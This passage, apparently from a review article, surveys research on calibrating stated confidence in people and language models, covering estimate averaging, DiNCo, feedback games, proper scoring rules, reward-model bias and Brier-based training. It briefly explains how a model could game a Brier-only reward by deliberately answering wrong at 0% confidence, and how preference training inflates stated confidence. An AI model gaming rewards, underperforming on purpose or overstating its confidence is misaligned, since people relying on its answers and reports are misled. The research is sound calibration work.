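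Epstein and colleagues offer a possible reason. Suppose that half of a model's possible chains of reasoning lead it to 90% confidence in "yes" and the other half to 90% confidence in "no". Any single reply will express high confidence, although the replies overall favor neither answer. Averaging the confidence in "yes" over many separate chains would give 50%. Reasoning that uncovers real evidence should raise a model's confidence, so the increase is a fault only when accuracy does not rise with it.

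### Averaging one person's estimates

Psychologists have tried something similar with people. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in 2008 that the average of two guesses from the same person is more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have added when people guessed again immediately, and about a third when they waited three weeks.

In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then make a second. Averaging the two improved accuracy more than averaging two estimates made without these instructions.

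Both results follow from how errors combine. If k estimates are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error variance of their average is:

variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Averaging five estimates reduces the variance by 80% compared with a single estimate if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Waiting before making a second estimate, or considering why the first might be wrong, helps by making the second error less like the first. Averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share, so it does little for someone whose estimates are consistently too high.

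### Five estimates in one reply

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking for several estimates improves models' judgments. The main experiment compared a single estimate with five weighted estimates in one reply. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings.

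In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he drove a truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for one estimate, it gave 2%. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.9%.

These five estimates are not independent, because the model writes them one after another in the same reply and can place them around its first idea. Jhang acknowledges that this is quite different from asking a person again three weeks later.

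The experiment also left out overconfidence and tested five other biases: being swayed by an irrelevant number, hindsight, neglecting base rates, judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, and favoring the status quo. Of the 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect, and at least six of those concerned only the single-estimate format.

Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for practical importance, and it was harmful. Models learned that something had happened and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

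Averages that were not part of the planned tests also varied by model. Asking for five estimates greatly reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers on Qwen3-8B but increased it on gpt-oss-120b.

A later experiment separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. It used four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, and problems with calculable answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

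| Request | Updating a probability | Combining rates framed as successes or failures |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| One estimate after written arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for weights increased the error on both kinds of problem. Taking a plain average of the same estimates instead of a weighted one changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase did not come from the arithmetic of weighting. Asking for several estimates helped with the framed rates, but most of the benefit of the weighted version came from Gemma. Writing out the calculation worked better than asking for more estimates.

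In another experiment, Jhang found that scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 increased the error on probability problems by 7 to 12 points compared with a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang recommended a scale from 0 to 20 for confidence in answers, so their advice may not extend to estimating probabilities in general.

### Rating rival answers separately

A method called DiNCo uses several judgments in a different way. Instead of averaging estimates of the same quantity, it checks whether a model's confidence in incompatible answers is consistent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes the steps. The model answers a question and produces rival answers, then rates each of them in a separate conversation. The program divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

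adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in the answer and its rivals

If the total is below 100%, the confidence does not change. A small language model finds rivals that mean the same thing as each other or do not contradict the answer, and the program gives these less weight. Finally, the program averages the adjusted confidence with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original.

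For example, a model might give 1980 a 60% chance of being an actor's birth year, 1990 a 60% chance and 1985 a 30% chance. These add up to 150%, and dividing by that total lowers its confidence in 1980 to 40%. If the model also answers 1980 in three of five repeated attempts, or 60% of them, its final confidence is the average of 40% and 60%, which is 50%.

Dividing an answer's confidence by the total for that answer and its rivals can change how answers to different questions compare. If two answers both start at 90%, but one has rivals totaling 10% and the other has rivals totaling 90%, the first stays at 90% and the second falls to 50%. DiNCo can therefore improve resolution as well as average confidence.

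The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on trivia questions and two larger models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in points, followed by the AUROC:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability that the answer is correct | 24.0 / 0.82 | 54.7 / 0.64 | 40.9 / 0.62 |
| Several guesses with probabilities in one reply | 34.1 / 0.60 | 33.8 / 0.63 | 53.5 / 0.57 |
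| Agreement among repeated answers | 23.6 / 0.79 | 22.0 / 0.75 | 17.0 / 0.75 |
| DiNCo | 9.7 / 0.88 | 8.9 / 0.79 | 8.8 / 0.76 |
| DiNCo without token probabilities | not tested | 16.1 / 0.61 | 7.9 / 0.70 |

DiNCo did much better than asking for several guesses in one reply. The researchers think this is because, when all the options appear together, a model can use arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. For Qwen3-8B, a hundred repeated answers per question did not match DiNCo, which used about ten requests.

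Jhang found no clear benefit from separate ratings in a similar comparison. Models rated three options either together or in separate conversations, and the errors were similar once each rating was divided by the total for the three options. But the separate ratings already added up to about 100% on average, so they revealed little inconsistency. Separate ratings probably help most on questions where a model readily accepts several incompatible answers.

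The last row of the table is closest to what someone could do in an ordinary chat window, where token probabilities are unavailable. In that row, DiNCo gave better calibrated confidence than a count of how often repeated answers agreed, but the count was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

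## Feedback, scoring and training

The methods described so far change how researchers ask for an estimate, without showing the judge how earlier estimates turned out. Weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration, make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn the result. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters also have weather records and computer models to work from, so feedback may not be the only reason for their success.

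### Training people

In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of this came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results.

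This pattern would make sense if people mainly learned to lower their stated confidence, for example by saying "100%" less often. One round of feedback is enough to learn that. But people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so a correction that suits one test can be too large or too small for another.

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from outside the laboratory. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency funded tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. One research team gave a random group of its forecasters less than an hour of training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that this group's scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The benefit extended to new questions over many months, but all the questions were about world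 events. The training also covered skills such as finding relevant base rates, so better calibration may explain only part of the gain.

### Why a squared-error score rewards honesty

The tournaments used the Brier score, which averages squared errors. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the judge reports q, the average cost is:

average cost = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

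The judge's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Someone who is 60% sure therefore gets an average penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. A scoring rule is called proper if people minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Some reasonable-looking scores are improper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same person's average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60%, 0.42 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%, so they would do best by claiming certainty.

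A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs correct. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will still report 90%. They can discover the error only by comparing many of their reports with the correct answers.

### A calibration game for language models

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit, created a game in 2012 to train people in calibration (*The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*). Players answer questions with two options, state a confidence from 50% to 99%, and gain or lose points. In *Credence Calibration Game?*, Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) had four models from 2024 play it: Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each in a small and a large version. After each question, they told the model its score, whether it was right, and whether it was currently overconfident or underconfident. They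 then gave it new questions in a prompt that began with a summary of its record in the game.

They used two scoring systems. The last two columns below show the average score for someone who is 60% sure:

| Confidence reported | Points if right | Points if wrong, exponential | Points if wrong, symmetric | Average, exponential | Average, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
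| 60% | 26 | −32 | −26 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 49 | −74 | −49 | −0.2 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 85 | −232 | −85 | −41.8 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 99 | −564 | −99 | −166.2 | 19.8 |

The exponential system is proper, because 60% earns the most. The symmetric system is not, because a player who is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong should always report 99%. If the models had responded to these incentives, the symmetric version should have made them more overconfident. Instead, it worked almost as well. These are the average expected calibration errors (ECE) for the four models:

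| Questions | Before the game | After the symmetric game | After the exponential game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (ten options, chemistry and computer science) | 59 points | 51 points | 50 points |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | 27 points | 21 points | 20 points |

The models were therefore probably responding to the statement that they were overconfident, not to the scores. A prompt containing only that statement might have worked just as well, but Fang and colleagues did not test one. The average AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 after the exponential game, so the game mostly lowered confidence in general. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, and by an average of 1.3 points across all eight.

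The gains carried over from two-option trivia to quite different questions, but large errors remained. More feedback did not consistently help. The small Qwen model's ECE was about the same after 5 questions as after 50, while the small Llama model improved somewhat more with 50.

Feedback on so few answers can also mislead. In a published example, Llama stated 80% confidence in its first answer, got it right and was told that it was "underconfident", although a single answer cannot show underconfidence. After a mistake at 90%, it was told that it was overconfident, but it stated 90% again for the next two questions.

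### Learning from failed contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025) tested whether models use feedback when making decisions. A model received nine offers, one after another, to write a short program for one dollar. For each, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted and failed, it lost a dollar. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences with each model.

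The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned considerably more by the ninth contract. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the right share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so a more capable model was not always a better learner. Every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average, even after failures.

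The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling which tasks they could solve. Accepting fewer contracts can still raise earnings. Suppose a model can solve 65% of the tasks in the half it is more confident about and 35% of those in the other half. It earns nothing if it accepts every contract, but an average of 15 cents per contract offered if it accepts only the more promising half. General caution helps here because it leads the model to use what it already knows about its chances when deciding which contracts to accept.

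The instructions told models that a failed contract "indicates that you were overconfident" and that they should be more judicious. The experiment shows that some models can apply this advice to their own record, but not that they would draw the lesson without being told. For most of the models, the experiment also used only tasks that all of them had solved or all had failed, so a model could do well by judging how hard a task was for models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

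### How human feedback can create overconfidence

Unlike feedback within a conversation, training permanently changes the model itself. Companies usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer assured answers, the chatbot can score higher by sounding sure, whether or not it is right. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined such comparisons and found that raters were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty.

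In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same reply, one with an added confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when human raters had rejected the reply. The human comparisons used to train reward models rarely include such scores, so the models may have learned to reward an assured tone and generalized this to numbers. They may also just reward higher numbers.

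Leng and colleagues report that ordinary training on human preferences made calibration worse. The training did push stated confidence toward the top of the scale, but for Llama 3 8B the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 44 points to 26. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after, so calibration improved only because the model got more answers right.

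### Changing what the reward model prefers

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. In the other, PPO-C, the program removes the confidence figure, has the reward model score the bare reply, and then adjusts that score:

reward = bare score + 2 × (bare score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

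If the recent average is 1, a reply with a bare score of 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. A reply with a bare score of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

The table shows averages over six question sets for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning:

| Training | Correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human feedback | 51% | 43 points | 0.55 |
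| Ordinary human feedback | 54% | 41 points | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 37 points | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 33 points | 0.54 |

Both corrections reduced the ECE without lowering accuracy, and the model's scores on tests of general conversation stayed about the same. But its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The PPO-C formula has the same flaw as the symmetric game. The reward changes linearly with confidence, so if a reply's expected score is even slightly above average, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%.

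A related method, which needs no separate reward model, did improve resolution. On school mathematics with written reasoning, it raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72, while extra training on the same replies without confidence scores raised it only to 0.60.

All these methods need only human preferences, so companies could use them for requests that have no correct answer. But a reply people like may still be wrong.

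### Training on the confidence figure

When correct answers are available, researchers can train a model with a proper score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score to the moment when a model writes its confidence. The model answers a question, and the program reads the probability that its output layer gives to each possible figure from 0 to 100. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

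loss = sum over figures of (probability of the figure) × (result − figure ÷ 100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write "90" or "60", the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.585. The researchers prove that the model minimizes its average loss by always writing the figure closest to its true chance of being right. Training only requires knowing whether each answer was correct, so nobody has to work out that chance beforehand.

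They trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on four other sets as well:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the other sets | Average AUROC on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

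Unlike the game, this training made the models' confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong, including on subjects not covered in training. The effect also carried over from percentages to the words "high", "medium" and "low". The loss does not reward more accurate answers, but better confidence estimates can improve accuracy indirectly. When the researchers sent Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for correction, final accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher with the trained version than with the original.

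The models learned more than knowledge of themselves. The researchers also trained Llama to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's estimates had an average ECE of 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own, and a slightly higher AUROC. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so it must have relied on the question and the answer.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

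Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and doesn't penalize a confident error more than a hesitant one.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward:

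reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

Combining the two goals could go wrong. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a reward of this kind among the methods it compares. In the combined reward, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns on average:

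p − p × (1 − p) = p²

The average reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to answer badly on purpose. It could have a reason under a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero it could get by deliberately answering wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and tested it on six other sets:

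| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: correct | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100%, so the model must have been almost completely certain of every answer. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also halved ECE on the other datasets, but the model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question still tended to add up to more than 100% on them.

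HotpotQA may have been especially well suited to learning calibration. The researchers had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was visibly missing. In a second experiment on mathematics, the Brier term reduced the ECE from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects, the ECE fell from 49 points to 25, while accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.9%.

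### What these methods take from psychology

Only the calibration game adapts a method for training people. ConfTuner and the combined reward use the Brier score, which psychologists also use, but Glenn Brier proposed it in a weather journal in 1950. The corrections to reward models come from studying how companies train chatbots. None of these training methods depends on a theory of why people are overconfident.

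Damani and colleagues tested something close to a psychological remedy by having models analyze their uncertainty before stating their confidence. For the model trained with the ordinary reward, this lowered the ECE from 37 points to 34 on HotpotQA and from 46 to 39 on the other sets. The model trained with the Brier term had ECEs of 9 and 26 points even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Changing the reward therefore helped much more than asking for the analysis, although the model with the Brier term had practiced such analysis during training.

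Training helped both people and models most on the task they practiced, and less on other tasks. But the models' AUROC also rose on unfamiliar questions, which a general drop in confidence cannot explain.

### How recent models score

All of these training experiments used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. ConfidenceBench (July 2026) scores 15 larger commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private questions with four options each. The questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer also answered them, with internet access and a minute per question.

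The table shows the volunteer and seven of the models. The fourth column gives the Brier score each would have had by stating its own average accuracy every time:

| Judge | Correct | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 9 points |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5 points |
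| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34 points |

The Brier score depends on how much a judge knows as well as on calibration, though the researchers treat it as a measure of calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.6 partly because Gemini got more answers right. The volunteer's confidence was more informative than either model's, improving on constant confidence by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Opus and 0.040 for Gemini. But one volunteer cannot represent people in general.

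Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This comparison makes them look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, got 67% of the questions right, and its confidence helped to identify its mistakes. Constant confidence is a fairer standard, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than that.

Mixing question types also makes good scores easier to achieve. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial puzzles right but only 28% of the unknowable questions. Someone with the same results who gave the average accuracy for each type as their confidence would have scored 0.157, halfway between the score for constant confidence and the volunteer's actual score. A model can therefore score fairly well by recognizing the type of question, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within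 each type.

Within each generation the larger model scored better, but newer models did not always score better than older ones, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 with the most reasoning. The comparison cannot show how much training for calibration contributed, because the models also differ in size, data and other training.
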